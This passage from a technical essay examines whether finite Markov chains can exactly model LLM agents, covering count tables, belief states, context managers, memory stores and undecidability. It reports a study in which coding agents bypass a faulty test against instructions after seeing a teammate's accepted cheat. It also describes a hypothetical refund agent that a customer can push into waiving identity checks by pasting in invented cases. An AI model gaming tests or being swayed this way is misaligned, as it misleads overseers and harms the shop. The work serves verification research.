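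Behaviour can also persist when the history has no influence on it. Neighbouring questions are similar, so a model that refuses one harmful request would probably refuse the next, even with no access to the conversation. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the topics, the average trace fell from 1.31 to 1.06. They conclude that history has less effect in incoherent conversations, but we would also expect this drop if similar questions caused much of the persistence.

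A further test holds the question fixed and varies only whether the previous turn showed the behaviour. It covers one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and uses questions that had produced both outcomes. The two probabilities of staying in the same state add up to between 1.03 and 1.20, depending on the question set. For refusals the totals are 1.17 and 1.05, compared with 1.57 and 1.59 in the main results. The two tests are not strictly comparable because they differ in model and question selection. Still, the previous turn seems to have a real effect, though a much smaller one than the main table suggests.

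These conversations are synthetic quizzes in which no turn refers back to an earlier one. The tests therefore do not cover cases where old text becomes relevant again, such as when a real customer writes "as I said at the start".

### One event that changes later behaviour

An average over ordinary turns can also miss the effect of a single unusual event. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on one such event, with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so a correct solution could not pass. The instructions forbade bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test. In many conditions, agents could also open a shared file listing their teammates' submissions, often labeled accepted or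 rejected.

In live teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In experiments that planted the record agents saw, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments. With gpt-4.1 the rate rose from 9% to 86%, and with gpt-5.6-terra it rose from 17% to 58%.

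A history window may need to include earlier problems. Vaid gave agents a second problem, with an empty record, in the same conversation as the first. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. A window that covers only the second problem puts both groups in the same state. If the groups are equally large, a Markov model with that window gives every agent a 51% chance of cheating, which is wrong by 19 percentage points for each group.

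When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% after an empty record. In this case, removing the earlier conversation from the context removed most of the effect. The effect was also absent in networks of 256 agents whose submissions carried no labels, where cheating spread on the first problem but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

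A state that records only whether the agent has seen a cheat would not be enough, because what happened to that cheat also affects whether the agent cheats. When an added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, cheating fell from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated. Four values would cover these cases: no cheat seen, a rejected cheat, an accepted cheat, and an accepted cheat that an audit later reversed. Adding them multiplies the number of states by four. Adding ten tokens to a history window multiplies it by about 10^53 for a vocabulary of 200,000. But controlled experiments were needed to find out that these four cases differ, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and used only programming problems with a faulty test.

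How much history matters also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so a chain that predicts its cheating might not need to record that event. However, 84 cases without a cheat are compatible with a cheating rate of up to about 3.5%.

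## What in-context learning has to remember

An accepted cheat is a single event, so one extra variable in the state can record it. In-context learning often depends on many small pieces of evidence. If the refund agent reads a hundred earlier cases, its estimate of how often staff waive the identity check may depend on all of them. A finite model of the agent must then include a summary of that evidence in its state, and the number of possible summaries grows with the length of the context.

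### Counting transitions

For one simple source, we can work out exactly what the summary must contain. The source is a Markov chain with two symbols, 0 and 1, and the predictor does not know its transition probabilities. Suppose the predictor has read 0010110. In this string, a 0 leads to another 0 once and to a 1 twice. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, give the best estimate if all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand:

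estimated probability of moving from i to j = (c + 1) / (N + k).

Here c is the number of moves from i to j so far, N is the number of moves out of i, and k is the number of symbols. The string ends in 0, so the estimated probability that a 1 comes next is (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.6.

The order of the moves makes no difference. The strings 0010 and 0100 each contain the moves 00, 01 and 10 once, so they provide the same evidence about the chain. The first symbol and the transition counts are enough for optimal prediction. The first symbol is needed because it determines the current symbol when combined with the counts. It can also carry a little information about the chain, which the formula ignores. Edelman and colleagues note that this information becomes negligible as the context grows.

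Merging strings with the same first symbol and counts meets the exact condition for grouping states, so the count tables are the states of an exact Markov chain. To count them, take a run of n transitions that starts at 0 and switches symbol s times. The start and s together determine how many switches went each way. The other n − s transitions are repeats, which can divide between 00 and 11 in n − s + 1 ways. If s is 0, only one table is possible. The total is therefore

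1 + n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 + 1.

A run of 1,000 transitions has 500,501 possible tables for a given starting symbol, or 1,001,002 for both, compared with 2^1,001 (about 10^301) possible strings. A model of the whole run also needs the tables for every shorter length, which brings the total to about 334 million.

A history window of 20 symbols has 1,048,576 states, slightly more than a count table needs for 1,001 symbols. The window discards all earlier symbols, but the table loses only the order of the transitions. If both symbols are about equally common, the window contains about ten transitions out of each, so an estimate of a probability near one half has a standard error of about 0.16, compared with about 0.02 for the count table.

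Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, show when this compression is valid. If a process keeps returning to its starting state and gives equal probability to any two strings with the same start and the same transition counts, it behaves exactly as if someone had drawn a Markov chain at random and run it. This suggests testing a language model by comparing its predictions on two contexts that have the same start and the same counts but different orders. If the predictions differ, the count table is not a valid state for that model.

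### Count tables for larger vocabularies

With k symbols, the table has k² entries, which must add up to n. For each symbol, the number of moves in must also equal the number of moves out, apart from a correction for the first and last symbols of the string. That gives k equations, one of which follows from the others, so k² − 1 − (k − 1) = k² − k entries can vary freely. For long strings, the number of tables therefore grows as n^(k²−k). Jacquet, Knessl and Szpankowski (2012), in *Counting Markov Types, Balanced Matrices, and Eulerian Graphs*, study these tables in detail.

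The exponent is 2 for two symbols, 90 for ten, and 870 for thirty. If the next symbol depends on the last m symbols, the exponent is k^(m+1) − k^m, which is 16 for k = 2 and m = 4.

For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the exponent is about 40 billion. The growth formula no longer applies, because a window of a million tokens is far too short to fill a table of that size. About 10^(5.15 million) windows contain every token exactly five times. We can reconstruct such a window from its first token, its table and, for each token, the order of the tokens that follow its appearances. There are at most 120 such orders per token, so at most 120^200,000, or about 10^416,000, of these windows share a table. They therefore have at least 10^(4.7 million) different tables. The window chain has 10^(5.3 million) states, so replacing windows with tables would hardly help, even if a first-order chain were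 a good model of language.

### When a known source needs infinitely many states

Even a predictor that knows the transition table can need a lot of memory if the source's state is hidden. The best summary of the past is then the predictor's belief state.

The standard example is a hidden Markov model called Mess3, with hidden states A, B and C. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that, at each step, stays in its current state with probability 0.90 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter of its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

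To update its belief, the predictor calculates how likely each state is after the move, multiplies by the probability that the state emits the observed letter, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Starting from equal probabilities, this gives:

| Letters read | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| AA | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
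| AB | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| BA | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Order matters here, since AB and BA lead to different beliefs. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Reading an A maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy of itself near the A corner, and the other letters do the same near their corners. Repeating this produces a fractal of copies within copies.

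Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, plotted 21,523,360 beliefs, the number of strings of up to 15 letters, for another version of Mess3. They estimated the fractal's dimension at about 1.9, where 2 would mean it fills the triangle. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, conclude that the predictive models of processes generated by hidden Markov chains generally have infinitely many states, so Mess3 is not unusual.

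A model checker can sometimes avoid these states. If a perfect predictor of Mess3 writes text by sampling from its own predictions, the text has the same distribution as the source's output, and the three hidden states describe it exactly. But if a customer writes some of the letters, the next letter depends on the predictor's belief. The belief also matters if an agent acts on it, for example by issuing a refund once it is 95% sure that the customer is genuine.

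### Beliefs inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter of Mess3. For every input, they recorded the residual stream, the 64-number vector that each layer reads and adds to. They fitted a linear map from these vectors to the correct beliefs, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal.

A flexible enough fit might produce any shape, so they ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted to 20% of the data reproduced it on the remaining 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

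A network trained on a second process kept information it did not need to predict the next bit. The process emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. An ideal predictor has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-bit probabilities. No single layer of the network represented all 36, but the layers together did. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31).

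This matters for choosing states because grouping contexts by their next-token probabilities may not give a valid abstraction. Shai and colleagues also describe a source that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. After reading either 01 or 10, an ideal predictor treats 0 and 1 as equally likely for the next bit. But the following bit is always 0 after 01, and is 1 with probability 3/4 after 10. A model that merges the two contexts therefore assigns the right probabilities to the next bit but not to the one after it.

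The experiments used sources with at most five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three tokens. The window was 10 tokens, so the Mess3 network had at most 88,572 possible inputs. Only the ideal predictor has an infinite set of beliefs. Shai and colleagues expect that for natural language the space of beliefs would be larger than the residual stream, so a transformer could represent beliefs only in compressed form. They did not show how the network computes its beliefs.

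Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how one-layer transformers update beliefs about a source's state. Exact updating goes through the letters in order, whereas attention processes all earlier letters at once. They found that attention starts from the belief without any context and adds a separate correction for each letter. If the source moves to each of its other states with probability x, the correction from a letter n steps back shrinks as (1 − 3x)^n. The resulting beliefs form a different fractal from the exact ones, and the feed-forward layer after attention transforms it into roughly the correct one.

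When x is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so the corrections alternate in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, and networks with one attention head did worse on these sources. A second head solved the problem by handling the negative corrections.

For Mess3, the attention weights depend almost entirely on distance. In the idealised equation, the network's sum can therefore be updated one letter at a time by multiplying the old sum by 1 − 3x and adding the new letter's correction. With x = 0.15, a letter ten steps back keeps 0.25% of its original influence. A finite model of this network could safely use a short history window or a rounded version of the sum, but Piotrowski and colleagues tested only small networks on one family of sources.

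### Rounding beliefs to a grid

Marzen and Crutchfield propose dividing the space of beliefs into boxes of side ε and using each box as a state. With ε = 0.01, 10,000 boxes cover every possible belief about three hidden states. Two beliefs in the same box differ by at most ε in total variation distance, and so do the probabilities they give to any future event, however distant. (Their own bound is slightly too small because it uses the diagonal of a box where the proof needs the sum of the differences.)

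They compare these boxes with windows that keep the last L symbols. For a fractal of dimension 1.9, reducing the lost information to a tenth multiplies the number of boxes by at most about 10^1.9, or 80. For windows, the factor depends on how quickly the influence of older symbols fades. If each extra symbol reduces the lost information by 15% and any of three symbols can appear at each position, the same reduction multiplies the number of windows by about 6 million.

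These figures describe a single rounding of an exact belief. A finite chain has to round after every symbol, so its errors can accumulate. For Mess3 the errors fade, because every hidden state can lead to every other. Birkhoff's theorem on positive matrices gives the rate. The distance between two beliefs can be measured as the largest difference in the log-odds they give to one state against another. In the version of Mess3 that Shai and colleagues use, each new symbol shrinks this distance to at most 17/19 of its previous value. If rounding changes any log-odds by at most r per step, the total error never exceeds 9.5r. With r = 0.01, the odds stay within 10% of their true values on a run of any length, and about 1.1 million grid points are enough.

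Learning a fixed rule from context is different because old evidence never stops being relevant. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.50 or 0.51, and a model initially considers both equally likely. One toss moves its belief from 0.500 to 0.505 or 0.495. If the model rounds its belief to the nearest 0.02 after each toss, both values return to 0.50, and it learns nothing from any number of tosses. An exact predictor would be almost certain of the coin's bias after 100,000 tosses. Relatedly, Shai and colleagues describe in-context learning as non-ergodic, meaning that different runs can stay in different regimes permanently.

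### Transformers that learn chains in context

These calculations describe ideal learners. To see what transformers do, several groups have trained them on sequences from many random Markov chains, so that the model has to infer each chain from the context.

Edelman and colleagues used chains with two or three symbols. Two-layer networks came close to the optimal predictions. In the first layer, each token attends to the one before it. In the second layer, the current token attends to tokens that followed earlier copies of itself, which is how the network counts transitions. During training, the networks first predicted all symbols equally, then relied on how often each symbol had appeared in the context, and finally learned to use transitions. One-layer networks never reached this last stage.

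They also trained networks on chains whose next symbol depends on the last two, with contexts of 200 symbols. Networks with three attention heads per layer succeeded, while those with one did no better than predicting from the last symbol alone. But Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, found that networks with one head per layer can overcome this limit with longer training. Two layers were enough when the next symbol depended on the last four, and three layers when it depended on the last eight, the longest dependence they tried. They also prove that three layers with one head each can compute the required estimate from counts for dependence on any fixed number of previous symbols.

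Some of their proofs need numerical precision that grows as log T, where T is the context length, to keep the error proportional to 1/T. A count that can reach T takes about log₂ T bits to store, so the summary needs more storage as the context grows. This fits Li and Cotterell's result that, under their assumptions, a transformer with fixed precision cannot count arbitrarily high.

Whether a network learns to count also depends on its size and training data. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, trained networks of width 8 to 512 on 1 to 10,000 chains, using 30 states per chain and sequences of 1,000 symbols. Networks of width 32 or less did not learn the task even with many chains. Larger networks memorised the training chains when there were few, and switched abruptly to estimating from context when there were enough.

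The networks that had learned to estimate were still less accurate on chains with fewer states or more evenly spread transition probabilities than those in training. Giving each sequence a fresh random encoding of its symbols made the networks much more robust, but slightly less accurate on chains like those in training. A count table would therefore be a reasonable state for modeling some of these networks but a poor one for others with the same architecture.

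General-purpose language models seem to be worse at this kind of inference. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues gave seven of them records of Rock-Paper-Scissors games and asked which of the listed strategies the players were using. Some players chose moves at fixed frequencies, while others reacted to previous moves. When the record grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds, accuracy fell for all seven models on fixed-frequency players and for nearly all on reactive ones. A simple statistical method identified every player correctly at every record length.

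In another test, the models continued sequences made from three different symbols, where each symbol depended on the previous one, two, four or eight. With up to four, most models did better than they would have by ignoring the order of the symbols, but performance dropped sharply with eight. A full transition table for eight previous symbols has 6,561 rows, and the longest prefix had 2,048 symbols, so no learner could have observed every row. But models also failed when the prompt contained the transition rules, which suggests that long rules are hard to apply as well as to infer.

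The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. But the game results show that a count table can be a perfect summary for an ideal learner and still predict a real model's behaviour badly. A verifier would have to fit the model's actual responses, including any decline as the context grows.

### Abrupt changes as examples accumulate

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of someone answering yes-or-no questions in line with a particular persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, and measured the probability that the model's next answer would fit the persona. As the number of examples grew, this probability changed little at first, then rose quickly and levelled off near 1.

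They explain this with a simple model of belief. Let N be the number of examples. The log-odds that the answer fits the persona are

b + γN^(1−α).

The number b reflects how unlikely the behaviour is without any examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α makes each extra example count for less. The behaviour becomes more likely than not when N passes

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose the refund agent follows this formula with b = −6, γ = 0.75 and α = 0.5, where each example is a case in which staff waived the identity check. Then:

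| Waived checks in the context | Log-odds | Probability of waiving the next check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −4.5 | 1.1% |
| 16 | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| 36 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 64 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 144 | 3.0 | 95% |

A Markov chain fitted to conversations with at most 16 such examples would never estimate the agent's chance of waiving a check at more than about 5%. A customer who pasted in 100 invented cases could raise the actual chance to 82%. More short conversations would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

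Adding N to the state would help, and a counter that stops at 200 multiplies the number of states by only 201. The log-odds also change smoothly with N, even where the probability rises steeply. But the verifier still needs data from long contexts, because short ones do not determine the threshold. The formula has three unknowns, so several values of α exactly fit the figures for 4 and 16 examples. The threshold would be 40 examples with α = 0, 64 with α = 0.5, and about 101 with α = 0.75.

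Bigelow and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between their formula's predictions and the model's behaviour, and of 0.97 for the thresholds. Their experiments also varied activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations and shifts the log-odds by a roughly constant amount. In the refund example, a shift of +3 would lower the threshold from 64 examples to 16. The held-out data differed from the fitted data in steering strength, not in the number of examples, so the high correlations do not show that a formula fitted to short contexts would predict behaviour in long ones.

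All the examples in a context also supported the same behaviour, and the formula describes averages over many contexts. A real log would mix waived and completed checks. Bigelow and colleagues did not test whether the model responds only to the totals of such mixed examples or also to their order. A single counter is a valid state only if the order makes no difference.

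## Scratchpads and external memory

The examples an agent learns from in context are all in its context window, so the window chain accounts for them. But an agent that works for days produces more text than the window holds. A context manager, the program around the model, then selects what enters the window at each step from the agent's scratchpad, tool results and saved notes. Whether a finite table can represent the agent depends mostly on what this program keeps.

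### What the context manager keeps

*Position* describes such a system as a triple (T, D, C). T is the transformer (not the vocabulary size, as in earlier formulas), which turns a window of N tokens into probabilities for the next token. D is the decoding rule that picks a token. C is the context manager, which keeps a string r that may be longer than the window. At each step, C copies part of r into the window, then updates r after the model writes a token.

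T and D never change, so r alone determines what can happen next. If D samples at random, the successive values of r form a Markov chain, which is an exact finite model whenever r can take only finitely many values.

| What the context manager does | Text it keeps | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| deletes the oldest text | one window | finite automaton |
| replaces old text with a summary | one window | finite automaton |
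| reads at the front, adds one token at the back | as much as the input | Turing machine with memory proportional to the input |
| reads at the front, adds one or two tokens at the back | no limit | Turing machine |
| reads and writes named entries in a store | no limit | Turing machine |

Truncation, which deletes the oldest text, gives the window chain because deleted text never comes back. Summarisation is also finite-state, although summaries can carry information much further. In the version that *Position* analyses, the manager waits until the window is nearly full, adds an instruction to summarise, and replaces the old text with the model's summary. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have commands that do this. The proof that this system is finite-state simulates it on a machine that reads its input once, from left to right. The machine needs room for one window and for the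 arithmetic of one transformer step. Neither depends on the length of the input, so the machine uses constant memory and can do no more than a finite automaton.

A model with a three-token window can work out whether its input contains an odd number of 1s by repeatedly summarising what it has read as one token. Given 1101, it summarises 11 as 0, for "even so far", which leaves 001. It then summarises 00 as 0, which leaves 01, and 01 as 1, for "odd". This needs only a few states, whatever the length of the input. No fixed window of recent tokens could replace the summary, because changing the first digit changes the answer however long ago the model read it. An agent that summarises can therefore have an exact finite model even when no finite number of recent steps is enough to define its state.

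The third kind of manager in the table treats r as a queue. It passes the first N tokens to the model, deletes the first one, and puts the model's new token at the end, behind any input the model has not read yet. If the model copies the first token each time, the string abc becomes bca and then cab, so nothing is lost. The string keeps its original length n, so a machine with memory for about n symbols can simulate the system. *Position* also proves the converse, that a suitable transformer with a window of only two tokens and a queue can simulate any Turing machine that uses memory proportional to the length of its input.

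A system with a queue for memory can check whether a text is the same passage written twice, however long the passage is, but a finite automaton cannot. With two symbols, there are 2^k possible passages of length k, and the automaton needs a different state for each of them at the halfway point. A finite model can therefore represent the queue system exactly for inputs up to any given length, but no single finite model can do so for all lengths.

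If the model can sometimes write two tokens for each one that the manager deletes, the queue can grow. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) prove in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that this is enough to simulate any Turing machine. They wrote out one universal machine, which can run any program, as 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly with a single prompt and a setting that always chose the most likely token.

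A store with named entries achieves the same and is closer to how agents work. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to a memory that maps names to values. A small program fetches the next prompt from the memory, inserts stored values into it, runs the model and saves any new values the model writes. The system simulates a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols. Each prompt corresponds to one state and contains the symbol at the current memory location, so the model receives at most 30 different prompts however long the computation lasts, and Schuurmans checked that it answers them correctly. A tester can therefore know exactly how the model responds to every prompt it receives and still be unable to say what the whole system will eventually do.

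*Position* cautions that this evidence comes from experiments on one model and does not explain how a transformer carries out the steps. It also points out that a context manager that can run Python programs makes the system Turing-complete whatever the transformer does. A coding agent that can write files and run code belongs in this class, so compacting its context into summaries does not by itself make it finite-state.

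A system's memory can also grow when the model's context window is fixed. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) lets Mistral-7B, which has a window of 32,768 tokens, answer questions about documents of up to a million tokens. The graphics processor holds keys and values for about 25,000 tokens at a time, and the rest go to the host computer's memory, which fills up as the document grows. When a request contains an unusual word, the program looks up earlier sentences with that word and makes their keys and values available to the model again. The system found codes planted in the text in at least 99 of 100 cases at every length from 32,000 to a million tokens. If the refund agent used this design, a customer could bring back a sentence from an old conversation by repeating a rare word from it, so the exact state would have to include the host's whole store.

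### When the window itself is the queue

In *Position*, the queue lies outside the window. The transformers in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* use the window itself as the queue, and the formal statement of their computing power is

WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)], for s(n) ≥ n.

For inputs of length n, s(n) is the window length on the left and the Turing machine's memory on the right, each up to a constant factor.

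The harder half of the proof shows that a transformer whose window only slides forwards can imitate a Turing machine, which moves left and right along a tape. The transformer uses its window as a queue, with the machine's current position at the front. Suppose the tape holds abc and the machine is at a. When the machine changes a to x and moves right, the transformer drops a and writes x at the end, giving bcx. To move back left, the transformer copies tokens from front to back until x returns to the front, from bcx to cxb to xbc. A move left takes almost a full rotation, so t steps of the machine take up to about t × s(n) tokens.

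A transformer with one layer and one attention head can simulate the machine. Each token records a tape symbol and the machine's current state. A positional signal gives the oldest token in the window the highest attention score, so the head always reads the front of the queue. The feed-forward layer then looks up the machine's rule for that symbol and state, and the model writes the result as its next token.

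As inputs get longer, the window has to grow in proportion to the memory the problem needs, and the positional signal has to change so that it still marks the oldest token. The rest of the transformer stays the same. A deployed model has a fixed window, so its exact Markov model is still the window chain.

### Questions that no checker can answer

A finite Markov chain cannot always represent an agent with unlimited storage exactly. Suppose an agent saves one yes-or-no fact about each customer and can repeat any of them on request. After k customers, its memory has 2^k possible contents, and any two of them lead to different answers to some later request. An exact model therefore needs at least 2^k states, and since k has no limit, no finite number of states is enough.

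An infinite model could still be exact, but no general method could answer questions about it. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every machine and input, whether the machine eventually halts. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given agent with an unlimited store ever issues an improper refund. We could then build an agent that simulates any machine on any input and issues an improper refund if and only if the machine halts. We could use the checker to decide whether the machine halts, which Turing proved impossible. The same argument applies to any action an agent can take on cue, so whether an agent ever takes a given action is undecidable in general.

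This rules out a method that works for every agent, but we can still prove things about particular ones. If the refund program itself rejects every account without a completed identity check, nothing in the agent's memory can lead to a refund to an unverified account. To prove this, the verifier needs a model of the refund program but not of the agent's memory.

### Why a finite disk does not help much

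Every real disk is finite, so a real agent has finitely many states, which makes the questions decidable in principle. A deterministic system with s bits of storage must stop or repeat an earlier state within 2^s steps, so a checker could run it for that long and see which happens.

A one-terabyte disk holds 8 × 10^12 bits, so it has about 10^(2.4 trillion) possible contents, far more than the 10^(5.3 million) states of the million-token window chain. Even a notes file limited to 1,000 bytes has about 10^2,408 possible contents. In its discussion of summaries, *Position* similarly gives a bound on the number of automaton states that grows exponentially with the size of the workspace.

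Most of these contents will never occur, and a method might be able to skip them. Still, no method is likely to be efficient in every case, and the same is true of checking a transformer's weights directly. The queue construction turns any machine with s cells of memory into a small transformer with a window of about s tokens. Deciding whether such a machine accepts its input is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory.

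Treating memory as finite because hardware is finite replaces an undecidable problem with state explosion, so the verifier still has no usable model. Building one requires finding the few parts of the store that affect the property being verified.

### A stale note in the refund agent's store

Suppose the refund agent keeps a file on each customer. For 10% of customers, the file contains a stale note, such as "identity confirmed" from an old conversation. The agent issues an improper refund on 5% of requests when the note is present and 0.1% when it is absent.

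A verifier who does not know about the note pools all requests and gets

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, or 0.59%.

This is the correct average. A chain built on it treats every request as an independent 0.59% risk, with the following results for one customer who makes 100 requests:

| Over 100 requests by one customer | Pooled chain | True value |
|---|---|---|
| average number of improper refunds | 0.59 | 0.59 |
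| at least one improper refund | 45% | 19% |
| at least three improper refunds | 2.2% | 8.8% |

The pooled chain spreads the risk evenly over all customers, but most of it falls on the tenth who have the note. A customer with the note has a 99% chance of getting at least one improper refund and an 88% chance of getting at least three. A customer without it has a 9.5% chance of getting at least one. The pooled chain therefore overstates how many customers ever get an improper refund and understates repeated losses by a factor of four. The second error is more serious for a shop worried about organised fraud.

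The 45% would be right for 100 requests from 100 different customers, since each would bring a fresh one-in-ten chance of a note.

Adding the note to the state fixes the model. The chain then has two copies, one with a rate of 0.1% and one with a rate of 5%, and it starts in the second copy for one customer in ten. If the agent can write or delete the note, the chain also needs probabilities for moving between the copies. With b yes-or-no notes, the number of states grows by a factor of 2^b, so twenty notes turn the four-state chain into one with about 4.2 million states. A model checker may handle that many, but the verifier also needs data from each copy, and some combinations of notes will be very rare.

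This note would show up in a customer's long-term record, whereas the manager's claim left no trace in the sequence of states within a conversation. After one improper refund, the chance that the customer has the note rises from 10% to 85%, and the risk of another at the next request rises from 0.59% to 4.3%. The verifier can detect this only if the logs link requests by the same customer instead of recording each one as a separate run.

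### When runs are not independent

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how to build agents, says that without stored experience "every episode is the agent's first", and treats this as a defect because the agent repeats its mistakes and cannot reuse successful strategies. The same lack of memory makes the agent easier to test. Fitting a Markov chain to recorded runs, as TraceToChain does, assumes that the runs are independent, and an agent that starts every session from the same blank state comes close to meeting that assumption.

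Memory kept between sessions removes this guarantee. Suppose we record 100 requests from each of 100 customers. If the 10,000 requests were independent, our estimate of the 0.59% rate would have a standard error of 0.08 percentage points. But requests by the same customer share a file, so the standard error is 0.17 points, which is what we would get from 2,150 independent requests.

The problem is worse if all customers share one store. Suppose the shared store has a one-in-ten chance of containing the stale note. Ten thousand requests to one deployment will give a rate near 0.1% or near 5%, never near the 0.59% average across deployments. More requests make the estimate more precise but don't show the rate in the other case. The tester would need many separate deployments, each with its own history.

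Clearing the store before every test makes the runs independent again, but it changes the agent being tested. In the example, the tests would then measure a rate of 0.1%. The gap between the measured and actual rates can also grow with use. Suppose the store starts empty, each request has a 0.1% chance of leaving a stale note behind, and nothing ever removes one. The rate of improper refunds for a customer then rises from 0.1% at the first request to 2.0% after 500, and tests on fresh accounts would not reveal this increase, however many were run.

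One response is to make the external memory part of the formal state. *Learning to Remember* (2026), which trains a model to maintain its own memory while reading long texts, defines an MDP whose state contains a summary, a bank of named entries, the current input and the recent tool calls. This formally restores the Markov property, but the state is then as large as everything the agent has stored.

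### Agents that rewrite a memory of fixed size

Another response is to build agents that are Markov by design. They discard the full history at every step and keep only a short text that the model rewrites. Their designers mostly wanted to save computation and stop long contexts from degrading the model's answers, but these agents are also much closer to what a verifier needs.

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits a long document into 5,000-token chunks. At each step the model reads the question, one chunk and a 1,024-token memory, then writes a new memory that replaces the old one. After the last chunk, it answers from the question and the memory alone. Each step fits in a window of about 8,000 tokens. The model learned what to keep through reinforcement learning, with a reward only for a correct final answer.

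| Length of the text | MemAgent, 14 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, whole text in one context |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 tokens | 80.5% | 75.0% |
| 112,000 tokens | 81.3% | 44.5% |
| 896,000 tokens | 75.8% | 2.3% |
| 3.5 million tokens | 71.1% | not tested |

The scores are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 questions at each length, so differences of three or four points could be chance. The gap between the two systems is far larger. Without reinforcement learning, the same memory scheme still lost much of its accuracy as texts grew longer.

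In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to agents that search for information. At each turn the model writes an internal state that combines its reasoning with what it wants to remember, and the program then deletes the previous turn. They trained the model on pairs of questions and tested it on up to sixteen at once. With sixteen, it answered 1.97 correctly on average, compared with 0.57 for a model with twice as many parameters that kept its whole history. Its context peaked at about 1,040 tokens, compared with 3,840 for the larger model. Two correct answers out of sixteen is still a poor result. The context also wasn't quite constant, since its peak rose from 640 tokens with two questions to 1,040 with sixteen.

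The state in Zhou and colleagues' system also lacked a turn count. Because the program deletes old turns, the model may be unable to tell how many it has used or when to stop, so they had the program add the number of turns left to each search result. A verifier's Markov model would need the same counter, which multiplies its number of states by at most 20, the turn limit for the harder tasks.

*IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses this design for web research. The state consists of the question, a report that the model rewrites every round, and the last action with its result. The agent worked for up to 2,048 rounds in a workspace of 40,000 tokens. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, its accuracy rose from 5.5% with a limit of two rounds to 50.1% with a limit of 2,048, according to the main text (the abstract gives 3.5% and 42.5%). An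 agent that was trained on the same data but kept its whole history, with a larger window of 64,000 tokens, scored 12.6 points lower on average over six tests.

Chen and colleagues describe their system as inspired by an MDP, and in their formula the environment's reply depends only on the current action. This assumption is reasonable for a search engine, which returns much the same pages whatever the agent did before. It fails for the refund agent, because a second refund request for the same order should get a different reply from the first. The state in that case includes both the workspace and the order database.

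When a text memory is an agent's only link to the past, a tester can save it, restart the agent from it a thousand times and count how often the next step goes wrong. If the tester also restores the database each time, the runs are independent and nothing from the earlier history can affect them. The tester can also edit one sentence in the memory, such as "identity confirmed", and measure the difference. If an agent keeps hidden stores in several places, it's hard to know whether a restart has reproduced its state.

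There are still far too many states to enumerate. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, a memory of 1,024 tokens has about 10^5,428 possible contents. To get a small chain, the verifier has to group these contents, and the exact condition for grouping is no easier to meet than before. For example, two memories that both mention a completed identity check may differ in one word that changes how the agent treats the next request.

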